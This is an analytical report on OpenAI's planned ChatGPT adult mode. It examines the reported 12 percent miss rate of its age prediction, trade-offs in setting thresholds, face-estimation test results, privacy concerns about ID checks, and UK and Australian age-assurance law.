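The reply is less convincing for a teenager who has never looked for a sexual chatbot. ChatGPT is already on this teenager's phone, probably for homework, and a parent who would object to a companion app may not object to it. In the keystroke study, 61 percent of the young users had used ChatGPT as a tool. The survey defined pornography as photos and videos, so we can't infer from it how a 14-year-old would respond to months of explicit conversation with something that seems to care.

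Attachment can also form without erotica. More than 450 of the young people in the keystroke study had talked to ChatGPT as a friend, several times the minimum number the researchers reported for romantic role-play. Adult mode would be responsible only for whatever sexual content adds to such a bond, and none of these studies compares minors who had explicit chats with similar minors who had only friendly ones.

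OpenAI would have trouble arguing that minors can find similar content elsewhere, because it backed a proposed California law that made no exception for companies whose competitors already offered it. OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in backing the measure on 9 January 2026, the same month as the council meeting. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would require AI companies to use age assurance and to prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romantic relationships.

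## What the 12 percent figure measures and what follows from it

Both sides of the argument need to know how many minors would get past the age gate, and most of the public evidence is a single percentage from the Wall Street Journal's report of 15 March 2026. According to Tangermann, the number came from people inside OpenAI. *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic* (Weatherbed, 2026), one of the fuller secondhand accounts, reports that the age prediction system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time.

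This is a miss rate, so it doesn't show how often the system took adults for minors.

Neither Weatherbed nor Engadget reports that OpenAI disputed the figure. If OpenAI had measured a much lower error rate, it would have had an obvious reason to say so, though it may prefer not to publish error rates while it faces lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

### How the number changed as people repeated it

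The words "at one point" matter because OpenAI keeps refining the model. Engadget and Weatherbed both use them, so they probably come from the Journal. Other writers summarising the same report changed the timing:

- The Decoder wrote "at times", as if the rate had reached that level more than once.
- da Costa, in *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*, wrote that the system "initially" made these errors, as if OpenAI might since have fixed them.
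- Tangermann wrote that it "has been misclassifying" minors, as if the problem was still going on.
- Keegan gave no time at all.

A reader could come away from these articles believing that the problem was over, recurring or permanent.

Ten days later, the Financial Times also reported an error rate. Business Today (2026) gives it as "over 10%" and says it increased the risk of underage access. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, the rate applied to the techniques OpenAI had introduced since the start of the year. Neither account specifies which kind of error the Financial Times meant.

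The Next Web changed "over 10 percent" to "approximately 10 per cent" and said that about one in ten users could be misclassified. This is a different claim, because most users are adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* included the 12 percent figure in its account of the Financial Times report, so a reader might think the Financial Times had confirmed another newspaper's number.

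Maybe it had, since twelve is over ten and Business Today's remark about underage access suggests a miss rate. But the same people may have given both newspapers the same number, in which case there was only one measurement. If heise online has the details right and the rate was a miss rate, the second report does add that it applied to the system OpenAI rolled out in January, and not just to an early prototype.

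### Two ways to be wrong

Age prediction sorts accounts into two groups, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | System treats the user as an adult | System treats the user as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| **User is a minor** | Miss | Correct |
| **User is an adult** | Correct | False alarm |

The miss rate depends only on the top row and the false alarm rate only on the bottom row, so you can't calculate one from the other.

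Engadget, The Decoder and Weatherbed all put the number of minors using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. Twelve percent of that is about 12 million.

A news report on the January rollout carried by LexisNexis gives ChatGPT 800 million weekly users in all, which leaves about 700 million adults. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the false alarm rate, so suppose it was 5 percent. That number is invented, and the sums also assume one account per person. The system would then:

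- treat 12 million minors as adults and restrict the other 88 million
- restrict 35 million adults and treat the other 665 million as adults
- treat 677 million accounts as adults' in total, about 1.8 percent of which would belong to minors

OpenAI could truthfully say that 98 percent of the people this system treats as adults are adults, even though it lets in about one minor in eight. The 98 percent figure sounds much better because adults outnumber minors seven to one, so even a large number of missed minors makes up a small share of the adult group. The one-in-eight figure matters more to parents, because it is closer to the chance that the system will treat their own child as an adult.

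The 1.8 percent is still useful for some purposes. For example, if OpenAI looked for the missed minors by checking accounts in the adult group at random, it would have to check about 56, on average, to find one.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose OpenAI lowers the amount of evidence the system needs before it treats someone as a minor. The table compares the example above with this setting, whose miss rate of 3 percent and false alarm rate of 15 percent are both invented.

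| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million | 3 million |
| Adults treated as minors | 35 million | 105 million |
| Minors' share of accounts treated as adults' | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Adults' share of accounts treated as minors' | 28% | 52% |
| Errors as a share of all users | 5.9% | 13.5% |

The second setting keeps out 9 million more minors but also restricts 70 million more adults, nearly eight for each additional minor. More than half of the people in the teen version of ChatGPT would be adults.

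The last row shows why The Next Web's "one in ten users" is a poor way to judge an age gate. The second setting makes more than twice as many errors as the first but lets in only a quarter as many minors. Treating every user as an adult would misclassify only 12.5 percent of them, because one user in eight is a minor, so having no age prediction would score better than the second setting by that measure.

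The significance of the figure depends on which error the Financial Times meant. An overall error rate of about 10 percent could come from a system that misses 4 percent of minors and wrongly flags 11 percent of adults, or from one that misses 40 percent of minors and wrongly flags 6 percent of adults. The first system might be acceptable for restricting access to explicit chat, but the second plainly wouldn't be.

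Moving the threshold can't get rid of both errors, because some 17-year-olds use ChatGPT in much the same way as some 19-year-olds. Only a better model, or better information about the user, can lower both rates at once.

The false alarm rate, meaning the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, would help show whether the 12 percent came from a weak model or a lenient threshold. If the system missed 12 percent of minors while flagging only 1 percent of adults, OpenAI had plenty of room to make the threshold stricter. If it was already flagging 20 percent of adults, the model was not good at telling the two groups apart, and a stricter threshold would have put more than 20 percent of adults in the teen version.

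### Where the threshold should be

A good argument for accepting many false alarms is that adults wrongly flagged as minors can appeal, while minors who pass as adults have no reason to report the error. OpenAI seemed to accept this argument in September 2025, when it wrote that it would put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict.

But false alarms cause problems too. Under the second setting, 105 million adults would have to choose between giving an outside company a selfie or ID and using a chatbot designed for teenagers. Many would resent it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that during the testing in November 2025, paying subscribers threatened on Reddit to leave for Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. In January, a user quoted by TechRadar planned to cancel and delete the account if OpenAI ever asked for a selfie.

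In December 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to identify teenagers without flagging adults. That is a sensible aim for a model, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold when the model can't do both. The company also hears far more often from adults it wrongly flags than from minors it misses, which could tempt it to be lenient whatever its stated priorities.

Adult mode also makes a miss more serious. If the system controls only the teen protections, a 12 percent miss rate is a big improvement on trusting the birth year users enter, because the system catches 88 percent of minors, including many who would otherwise have got the adult version by entering a false year. Once the system also unlocks erotica, the 12 percent it misses get material that ChatGPT was previously supposed to refuse everyone.

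OpenAI could have dealt with this by using two thresholds. In the example, it could have kept the first setting for the teen protections and used the second for adult mode, which would have given 3 million minors access to erotica instead of 12 million. Thirty-five million adults would have been in the teen version, and another 70 million would have had ordinary ChatGPT without adult mode until they proved their age. That looks better for nearly everyone than a single threshold, because going without an optional feature is a smaller imposition than getting the teen version. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it planned anything like this, so the 12 percent rate might not have applied to adult mode.

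### Adults in the teen version

False alarms did happen. Before the official rollout, PiunikaWeb found free and paying users complaining that OpenAI had emailed them to say it thought they were under 18. One user posted examples of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and the thread got hundreds of upvotes. Another asked why paying by credit card didn't prove they were an adult.

A third subscriber replied to the email, pointing out that their Google account was more than 18 years old. OpenAI corrected the age by hand and didn't ask for ID. If that story is accurate, the system had flagged someone whose account age alone could have shown they were an adult, although the model may not have had access to that information.

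The errors continued after January. TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, a problem it traced to the testing a couple of months earlier. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers might all lead the system to classify an adult as a teenager. This is plausible, given the signals OpenAI lists, but the article doesn't show that any of these factors caused a particular mistake.

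YouTube's age prediction also wrongly caught "countless" accounts belonging to adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). OpenAI concedes on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", then gives advice for adults who think their age category is wrong.

None of this gives a false alarm rate. With 700 million adults, even a rate of 0.1 percent would put 700,000 of them in the teen version, enough to produce many complaints on Reddit, as would a rate of 10 percent. The complaints therefore show little more than that OpenAI hadn't set the threshold so leniently that adults never noticed it.

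### Is 12 percent normal for this kind of system?

OpenAI said in its defence that it performs about as well as the rest of the industry. The Australian trial of age assurance is little help in checking this, because the "high reliability" it found in some systems can't be compared numerically with 12 percent.

A fair comparison would need both error rates for several companies, measured on similar users. Both rates are needed because any company can match a competitor's miss rate by flagging more adults as minors. The users need to be similar because it is much easier to tell minors from adults on a service used mainly by 10-year-olds and 40-year-olds than on one popular with students just under and just over 18.

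Age is probably hard to estimate from how people use ChatGPT. Homework is a useful clue that someone is young, but first-year university students have homework too. Activity at three in the morning could come from a night-shift nurse or a teenager on holiday. The error rate might also change during school holidays, since a model that relies on when people are active could be better at identifying teenagers in term time. OpenAI can test for all of this and may well have done so.

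### What OpenAI hasn't published

OpenAI gave no accuracy figure when it announced the rollout in January, and its current help page doesn't give one either. For the 12 percent, the public doesn't know:

- which accounts OpenAI tested, and how many
- how it knew the users' real ages
- where it had set the threshold, and whether the result took account of its rule that doubtful cases get the teen version
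- when it ran the test, and in which countries
- whether it counted minors who had already given their real age
- how the misses were spread between younger and older teenagers

Some of these gaps could change the meaning of the number a lot.

To measure a miss rate, OpenAI needs a set of accounts that it knows belong to minors. The easiest to find are those of teenagers who gave an honest birth year, but ChatGPT restricts those accounts anyway. The model needs to catch the teenagers who lied, and OpenAI's records list them as adults. Accounts linked to a parent's would be a better source, though a teenager who agrees to parental controls may not behave much like one who is avoiding them. People who have verified their age through Persona are probably mostly adults who wanted to leave the teen version.

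The model uses the user's stated age as one of its signals, so the test would be far too easy if OpenAI ran it on honest teenagers without hiding the ages they had given. A 12 percent miss rate on that test would be alarming, whereas the same rate would be rather impressive on a well-chosen sample of teenagers who had lied about their age.

The 12 million figure also depends on whether OpenAI counted minors who gave their real age. Suppose half of the 100 million minors did, so ChatGPT restricts those 50 million immediately. If the 12 percent covers only the other half, 6 million minors get through. If it covers all 100 million, 12 million get through, all of them from the 50 million who lied, and the model would be missing 24 percent of the minors it was supposed to find.

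The size of the test matters less, unless the test was very small. If OpenAI found a 12 percent miss rate in a random sample of 200 minors, the true rate could easily be from about 7.5 to 16.5 percent. With 10,000 minors, the range would shrink to between 11.4 and 12.6 percent. OpenAI has many accounts, but it knows the user's age for far fewer of them.

The 12 percent figure also doesn't show how old the misclassified minors are. A 17-year-old is presumably harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is. If there were equal numbers of minors at each age from 13 to 17, with miss rates of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 percent, the average would be 12 percent. Half of the 12 million misses would then be 17-year-olds, and only 400,000 would be 13-year-olds. If the miss rate were instead 12 percent at every age, 2.4 million 13-year-olds would be misclassified as adults. Most people would find that much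 worse, even though the overall rate is the same.

### Why 12 million is neither a count nor a ceiling

Multiplying 12 percent by 100 million gives a rough estimate of 12 million minors whom the system would have treated as adults in a given week. Engadget and Weatherbed present this as what the error rate would have meant for adult mode. Da Costa summarizes it as a present fact, writing that age verification "fails for 12 million minors", but adult mode never launched, and the calculation applies a miss rate from an unknown date to a weekly audience reported in March.

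Many of those minors would never have asked for erotica, and OpenAI had promised not to offer it to anyone who didn't. In the keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues, about 16 percent of the young users had tried sexual role-play with an AI at least once. The same share of 12 million would be about 1.9 million minors. This is a very rough guess, because the study covered only American families who paid for monitoring software, and because the minors whom the system misses aren't a random sample of all minors. ChatGPT's model uses the topics people discuss to estimate their age, so it could be more likely to classify a teenager as an adult if they often ask about sex. The minors who got through would then be more interested in adult mode than average.

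Other factors raise the number. The 100 million is a weekly figure, and more minors than that will use ChatGPT over a year. Predictions also change over time, so the system might recognise a 15-year-old as a minor one month and classify them as an adult the next. Minors who borrow a parent's account aren't counted as misses.

Adult mode would also have given teenagers a new reason to fool the system. Passing for an adult already got them out of the teen protections, which some may never have noticed, but with adult mode it would also have unlocked erotica. Some would have tried to work out what makes an account look adult and shared the answer. If OpenAI measured its miss rate on teenagers who weren't trying to pass for adults, the rate could be too low for those who were.

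Even the 100 million is uncertain, because OpenAI has to determine which users are minors before it can count them. If the figure comes from the ages people gave at sign-up, it leaves out minors who claimed to be adults. If it comes from age prediction, it includes adults the system wrongly flagged and leaves out minors it missed. In the first worked example, the system treats 123 million accounts as minors', but only 100 million accounts belong to minors.

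A minor whom the model mistook for an adult might have faced a second check before getting into adult mode. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was relying on prediction, but Business Today wrote that the feature would "likely" require users to verify that they were over 18, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's app code pointed to planned age verification. If OpenAI had required that of everyone, the 12 million minors would have faced the second check, and only those who passed it would have got into adult mode.

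## Whether stricter proof of age would have closed the gap

Altman promised erotica for "verified adults", but the estimate of 12 million minors assumes that users predicted to be adults would have got into adult mode without any further check. The actual number depends on which checks OpenAI planned and how well they work.

### Which gate OpenAI planned

The most direct evidence is unreleased text in ChatGPT's Android app, published in Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026). The text describes a setting, limited to users aged 18 and over, that would let ChatGPT use "spicier, adult-themed language" when the user asked for it. It also includes the line "some settings require age verification".

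That line could mean that OpenAI intended to send everyone who switched on the setting to Persona, its outside identity checker, or that it wanted proof only from users it had classed as minors. Android Authority guessed that OpenAI would rely on age prediction, and that adults wrongly classed as minors could regain access by taking a selfie through Persona. The site said it had no direct clues, and warned that features in unfinished code may never come out.

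News reports disagree in the same way. A January report carried by LexisNexis described Altman's plan to offer mature content to users who verify their age, while The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was relying on age prediction. The word "verified" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because OpenAI also uses "verify" for a selfie check.

Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the company wanted to get better at age prediction before it introduced adult mode. This suggests that adult mode would have relied on prediction, since it would be strange to wait for better prediction if every user had to show proof anyway. The remark isn't conclusive, because OpenAI might have used prediction to decide who saw the setting and then asked those people for proof.

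OpenAI does seem able to demand proof, through the compulsory verification notice that some accounts get. But it hasn't published:

- whether users it predicted to be adults would have needed any further check
- whether a selfie would have been enough
- how old a face would have had to look
- whether someone classed as a minor could have got into adult mode by appealing

### What a second check does to the numbers

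Suppose everyone predicted to be an adult also had to pass a second check, and that this check wrongly passed 5 percent of minors, a rate invented for this example. Of the 12 million minors wrongly predicted to be adults, 600,000 would pass the second check, or 0.6 percent of the 100 million minors who use ChatGPT in a week.

That result depends on how OpenAI combines the checks. At present, a user whom the system classes as a minor can take Persona's age check, and passing it overrides the prediction. If adult mode had worked the same way, the 88 million minors whom the prediction caught could have tried the second check. If all of them had tried it and 5 percent had passed, 4.4 million would have gained access.

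| How the gate works | Minors who get in if all 100 million try |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone decides | 12 million |
| Prediction decides, but anyone it classes as a minor can appeal through the check | 16.4 million |
| Everyone has to pass the check, whatever the prediction | 5 million |
| Everyone has to be predicted an adult and also pass the check | 0.6 million |

Most teenagers would never try, so the real numbers would be much smaller. But the table shows that a second check multiplies the protection only if users have to pass both. With the 5 percent false alarm rate from the earlier example, that rule would shut out 35 million adults with no way to appeal. A more sensible design might accept a selfie from people predicted to be adults and require a document from those predicted to be minors.

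The estimate of 600,000 also depends on the two errors being independent, so that a minor who gets past the prediction is no more likely than any other minor to get past the second check. This is probably false. A 17-year-old is more likely than a 13-year-old to use ChatGPT like an adult and to look like one. Teenagers who lied about their birth year may also be more willing to cheat on the next check. If the second check passed 15 percent of the minors who got past the prediction, 1.8 million would get past both.

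### How software estimates age from a face

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The software learns which patterns, such as skin texture and bone structure, go with which ages, and uses them to estimate the age of the person in a new photograph. It can delete the photograph as soon as it has the estimate.

The estimate is often wrong by two or three years, which matters a great deal for someone aged 17 and a half but hardly at all for a 40-year-old. If the age limit were 30, the software would struggle most with 29-year-olds. Measured in years, its errors are smaller for young people. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, found that the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies and by three and a half years for 30-year-olds.

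The usual remedy is a buffer above the minimum age. A shop that can't sell alcohol to anyone under 18 may ask for ID from everyone who looks under 25. A website can similarly use software to admit anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more and require everyone else to prove their age in some other way. A 17-year-old then gets through only if the software overestimates by more than seven years. The burden falls on adults under 25, most of whom look their age and so have to provide the other proof.

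### What the American tests found

Hanaoka and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which tests any algorithm developers submit. They tested the algorithms on around eleven million photographs of people whose ages were known, taken from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 update of their report covers 33 algorithms.

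The main results for age gates in *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) come from immigration-office photographs, about a million images of 800,000 people. When the required age estimate was 25, between 1.9 and 52 percent of 17-year-olds still passed, depending on the algorithm, with a median of about 8 percent. Fourteen-year-olds passed much less often, with rates from 0.1 to 25 percent.

The table compares the newest algorithms from two established developers, Idemia and Yoti, with the weakest in the test.

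| | Idemia | Yoti | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass, required estimate 25 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52% |
| 17-year-olds who pass, required estimate 28 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 26% |
| 20-year-olds who fail, required estimate 25 | 90% | 76% | 28% |
| 20-year-olds who fail, required estimate 28 | 97% | 93% | 56% |
| All adults aged 18 to 71 who fail, required estimate 25 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| All adults aged 18 to 71 who fail, required estimate 28 | 19% | 15% | 11% |

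Raising the required estimate from 25 to 28 cuts Yoti's errors on 17-year-olds by more than two thirds, but then only 7 percent of 20-year-olds pass. The figures for all adults give every year of age equal weight. ChatGPT's adult users are probably younger on average, so a larger share of them would fail.

The weakest algorithm looks like the kindest to adults only because it tends to overestimate ages, so it waves through adults and minors alike.

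Yoti is a useful example because OpenAI was using it for age checks in October 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. By January OpenAI was sending users to Persona, whose name is not among the 33 algorithms. Using Yoti's results, it is possible to replace the invented 5 percent with a measured rate:

- If the 12 million minors were spread evenly over ages 14 to 17, the face check would wrongly pass 3.3 percent of them, or about 400,000.
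- If they were mostly older teenagers, in the proportions of the earlier example where half of the misses were 17, it would pass 4.8 percent, or about 580,000.

So the overlap between the two errors could increase the number by nearly half, even if the minors who got past the age prediction looked no older than others their age.

Picture quality could matter more. The immigration-office photographs are well lit and taken from the front. The border photographs, taken by webcam, have lower contrast and heads at an angle, so they are probably closer to a teenager's selfie. Yoti's algorithm passed 20 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 and 8 percent of boys on the webcam photographs, compared with 6 and 1 percent on the better ones. With equal numbers of girls and boys, 1.6 million of the 12 million would get through. Idemia's algorithm did almost as well on the webcam photographs as on the better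 ones and would let in only about 110,000, so the choice of supplier could change the result by a factor of about fifteen.

Error rates also differ between groups, so an average can hide much higher rates for some teenagers. On the better photographs, Yoti's algorithm passed 12 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 0.6 percent of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. With most of the algorithms, girls passed more often than boys.

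Real use would also differ from the test because a person in front of a camera can try again, whereas NIST gave each algorithm stored photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the software on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographs himself every day. The estimates changed by one to three years on average from one picture to the next. If a 17-year-old had a 6.7 percent chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 29 percent chance of passing at least once. The true figure would be lower, because the software consistently estimates some people to be too young to pass, but a service that allows unlimited retries would still let through more minors than its test results suggest.

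NIST also didn't test disguises, make-up or attempts to show the camera something other than a live face. Hanaoka notes that a working system usually needs separate software to detect such attempts.

The technology is still improving. In May 2026 a new Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false positive rate in the test that required an estimated age of 25, at 1.7 percent, give or take one point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Two older Dermalog algorithms had passed 13 and 15 percent of 17-year-olds. The article doesn't specify which ages the new figure covers, so Dermalog may have improved somewhat less than these numbers suggest.

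### What the Australian trial found

Australia's 2025 trial tested the software on live people, mostly schoolchildren. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) reports more than 27,000 facial image tests of systems from 13 vendors. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, which sounds accurate enough for most purposes.

The results at the age limits were much worse. When six systems had to decide whether someone was 16 or over, they passed 73 percent of 15-year-olds, 59 percent of 14-year-olds and 25 percent of children under 13. They also turned away 14 percent of the 16-year-olds. The organisers had already left out two systems that did consistently badly. (Their text gives lower rejection rates than their table, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

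These systems appear to have used 16 as the cut-off, with no buffer, which would explain why they did so much worse than most of those NIST tested. The organisers write that it is a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit without either a margin of error or a buffer. Their example for an 18+ service is to accept people who look 21 or over, refuse those who look under 15 and ask everyone in between for more proof.

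They also report that false passes at an 18+ gate approach zero by an estimated age of 21 or 22. This looks optimistic next to NIST's figures. With a required estimate of 25, half of the algorithms NIST tested still passed about 8 percent of 17-year-olds or more. A company choosing a buffer for erotica would be wise to start from NIST's more pessimistic results.

Persona took part in the Australian trial, and the Age Check Certification Scheme lists it among the suppliers whose clients set the confidence threshold themselves. If that arrangement applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have required users to look older for adult mode than for turning off the teen protections. It could also have sent doubtful cases to a document check, which Persona supports.

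### Was 12 percent up to industry standards?

These tests allow a rough check of OpenAI's claim that its age prediction met industry standards. In the NIST test that required an estimated age of at least 25 to pass, 29 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed less than 12 percent of minors, with ages 14 to 17 weighted equally. The median was about 4 percent. By that measure, OpenAI's prediction was well below average.

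OpenAI's 12 percent, on the other hand, compares very well with the Australian results at the 16+ gate. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair. The Australian table covers children within a few years of the limit, while OpenAI's figure presumably covers all its underage users. NIST's algorithms had a seven-year buffer, and as a result they rejected between 4 and 14 percent of adults. They also used photographs, while OpenAI's model had only account data and behaviour.

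The fairest comparison would be with other systems that infer age from behaviour and records. According to Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E*, these can draw on electoral enrolment, school year and transaction history. An entry on the electoral roll is much stronger evidence of adulthood than late-night chatbot use. OpenAI's published signals include nothing comparable to an electoral record, so the company may have been doing about as well as anyone could with the signals it had.

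But this defence only helps OpenAI when it uses the prediction to decide who gets the teen protections. For an 18+ feature, a company can collect better evidence, and a seven-year buffer is conventional when the legal limit is 18. If OpenAI had planned to open erotica based on the prediction alone, the prediction should be compared with a good face check that uses a buffer, and its 12 percent error rate falls short of that standard.

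### What document checks add

A document check avoids the problem of the 17-year-old who looks 25. If the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, the date of birth is exact, so someone a week short of 18 fails as reliably as a 13-year-old. The remaining errors come from forged documents, other people's documents and mistakes in comparing the photograph with the selfie.

OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for Persona, so it is unclear how often these happen. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that an early preview of NIST's work suggested face estimation with a good threshold could be about as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document. That comparison seems to involve only reading the date. Persona also compares the document with a selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use an older sibling's ID.

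A one-time age check cannot stop a minor from using an account that an adult has verified, and OpenAI stops running age prediction once a user has verified. The company could have kept running it on accounts with adult mode turned on, and asked for a new selfie when the user's behaviour changed. Adults would have found that annoying, but it would have caught some of the minors whom even a perfect document check misses.

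### The case against showing your face or your papers

Privacy advocates object that strict age checks make millions of adults hand over sensitive data so that a company can keep out a much smaller number of minors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that IDs and biometrics make age checks more reliable, but notes that they also give platforms a lot of personal information. It worries most about smaller chatbot companies, which get less scrutiny than OpenAI and might be tempted to use the data for advertising.

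In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had compromised an outside customer-service provider and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The provider had the photographs because it reviewed appeals about age. ChatGPT users who appeal face a similar risk, since they too send their documents to an outside company after a system did not classify them as adults.

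A leak connected with adult mode could do more harm than that. People can't change their face or date of birth as they can a stolen password, and a record that someone verified their age for erotica reveals something about their private life even if their chats stay secret. This could be dangerous for a gay user in a hostile family or country. Many adults would sensibly avoid the risk, so a feature meant to give adults more freedom would exclude those with the most reason to be careful.

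Some adults also have no valid government ID. A 45-year-old without one can probably pass with a selfie, but most 20-year-olds can't if the required age estimate is 25. The adults shut out would mainly be those without ID who are young or look young. Where Persona requires both a selfie and an ID, as it may in Italy, older adults without ID would be shut out too.

Some users quoted by TechRadar suspected that OpenAI was using teen safety to prepare people for full identity checks. Others worried that it might train its models on what they submitted, but OpenAI's rules don't support that fear, because the company never receives the images.

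Persona's seven-day deletion rule is a good answer to part of the breach problem. If the company keeps to it, a thief would find at most about a week of uploads, rather than everything since January. Users still have to trust that the deletion happens, and a week of uploads from a service this size could be a lot of documents. In Australia, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) concluded that data handling was "robust, appropriate and secure". Yet the trial's preliminary findings, quoted by Biometric Update, said some providers were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The organisers warned that this could lead to unnecessary data collection and a higher risk of breaches.

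John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group argued that the evidence contradicted some of the favourable claims in the preliminary report.

A better answer is to collect less data. Some systems in the trial estimated age on the user's own phone and never sent the picture anywhere. One of these, from the supplier Privately, usually took under five seconds, even on cheap Android phones. Another supplier, Verifymy, works with digital wallets and can send a website only "Over 18: Yes". A user could verify their age once in the wallet, and neither the website nor anyone who hacked it would get a name, a face or a date of birth.

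Persona gives OpenAI a ChatGPT user's date of birth or an age estimate, rather than a yes or no on whether the user is an adult. OpenAI needs a birth date to know when a 17-year-old turns 18, but a yes would have been enough for a feature closed to everyone under 18.

The privacy objections are also weaker against an age check for adult mode than against one for all of ChatGPT, because an adult who refused the check would have lost only an optional feature. A strict check for adult mode is therefore easier to justify, especially if it runs on the user's phone and requires documents only when the estimated age is too low.

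## What the law requires of an age check for explicit chat

None of the main rules that might have applied to adult mode caps the share of minors an age check may miss. They set general tests such as "highly effective" or "reasonable", and some also list methods a company can use. In much of the world, with Australia the clearest exception, a company could probably have lawfully used an age check that missed one minor in eight for text-only erotica. This is mostly because the strictest rules don't cover text or general-purpose chatbots.

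The table shows the position in March 2026, when OpenAI halted the feature.

| Rule | Would it have covered adult mode? | Error limit | Methods | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Online Safety Act | Probably not, because it was text only | None | Open list | "Highly effective" checks |
| Australia, age-restricted material codes | Yes, if the text was explicit enough | None | Open list that includes AI estimation | "Appropriate" and demonstrably reasonable |
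| EU, Digital Services Act | Unclear | None | Guidelines favour age verification for pornography | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures |
| Texas, pornography law | Probably not | None | ID or transaction records | "Reasonable" age verification |
| California, companion chatbot law | Probably, but it requires no age check | None | None | Reasonable measures for known minors |

### United Kingdom

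Part 5 of the Online Safety Act covers services that publish their own pornography. Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online* includes "certain Generative AI tools" among these services. They have had to check ages since January 2025. The checks are meant to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter the pornography, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*. A service can use age verification, age estimation or both, but the check must be highly effective at telling whether a particular user is a child.

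Ofcom has four criteria for age checks, with no pass mark for any of them: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. The methods it accepts include ID matching, open banking and estimating age from an email address, according to The Daily Perspective's *UK Regulator Clarifies What 'Highly Effective' Age Checks Really Mean* (2026). Predicting age from chat habits isn't among Ofcom's examples, but the list is open-ended, and the email method also infers age from a person's online activity.

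OpenAI could have argued that minors aren't "normally" able to get in if the system stops seven out of eight of them. Ofcom could have answered that "highly effective" must mean close to the best available, and that good face checks with a buffer miss fewer minors. Ofcom's argument would probably have been stronger.

Part 5 might never have applied to adult mode, though, because it doesn't cover pornographic content that consists only of text, even with an emoji added, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026). Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) likewise ties the duty to pornographic images, video and audio. OpenAI's distinction between smut and pornography therefore mattered legally in Britain, whether or not the company intended it to. If OpenAI had later added explicit images or voice, it would have needed highly effective age checks for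 those.

Ofcom treats a chatbot as unregulated under the Act if it interacts only with its own user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so OpenAI probably has some duties to children as the provider of a search service. But the Act's list of the content most harmful to children, which applies to search services, also leaves out text-only pornography. OpenAI couldn't count on the exemption lasting, because in December 2025 the government was already considering changes to the rules on chatbots.

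### Australia

Australia's codes on age-restricted material took effect for AI chatbots on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI halted adult mode. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the regulator, eSafety, made them enforceable by registering them.

Text is not generally exempt. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* defines pornography to include written and AI-generated content. The binding definitions, in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), cover text less directly. One restricted category is material that "describes sexual activity in a high impact manner", and "material" includes text. Companies have to judge such text roughly as Australia's classifiers would judge a film, so a graphic love scene might fall within the category while a mild one might not.

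eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) sets the rules for generative AI and exempts a service whose controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". OpenAI could at least argue that ordinary ChatGPT qualified, because it was supposed to refuse explicit role play. Adult mode would have ended that argument, because its purpose was to generate explicit text.

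OpenAI would then have had to work through several steps:

1. Assess the risk that Australian children would generate the material, taking into account how many children use the service and whether it allows such material.
2. If the risk was high, put age assurance and access controls in place before anyone could generate the material, as far as was technically feasible and reasonably practicable.
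3. If the risk was moderate, either do the same or prevent the material altogether. Preventing it would have defeated the point of adult mode, so OpenAI would have needed age checks here too.
4. Keep testing whether the checks worked.

A high-risk service must also look for ways to reduce the danger before making a change likely to significantly increase children's ability to generate restricted material. Launching adult mode would have been such a change.

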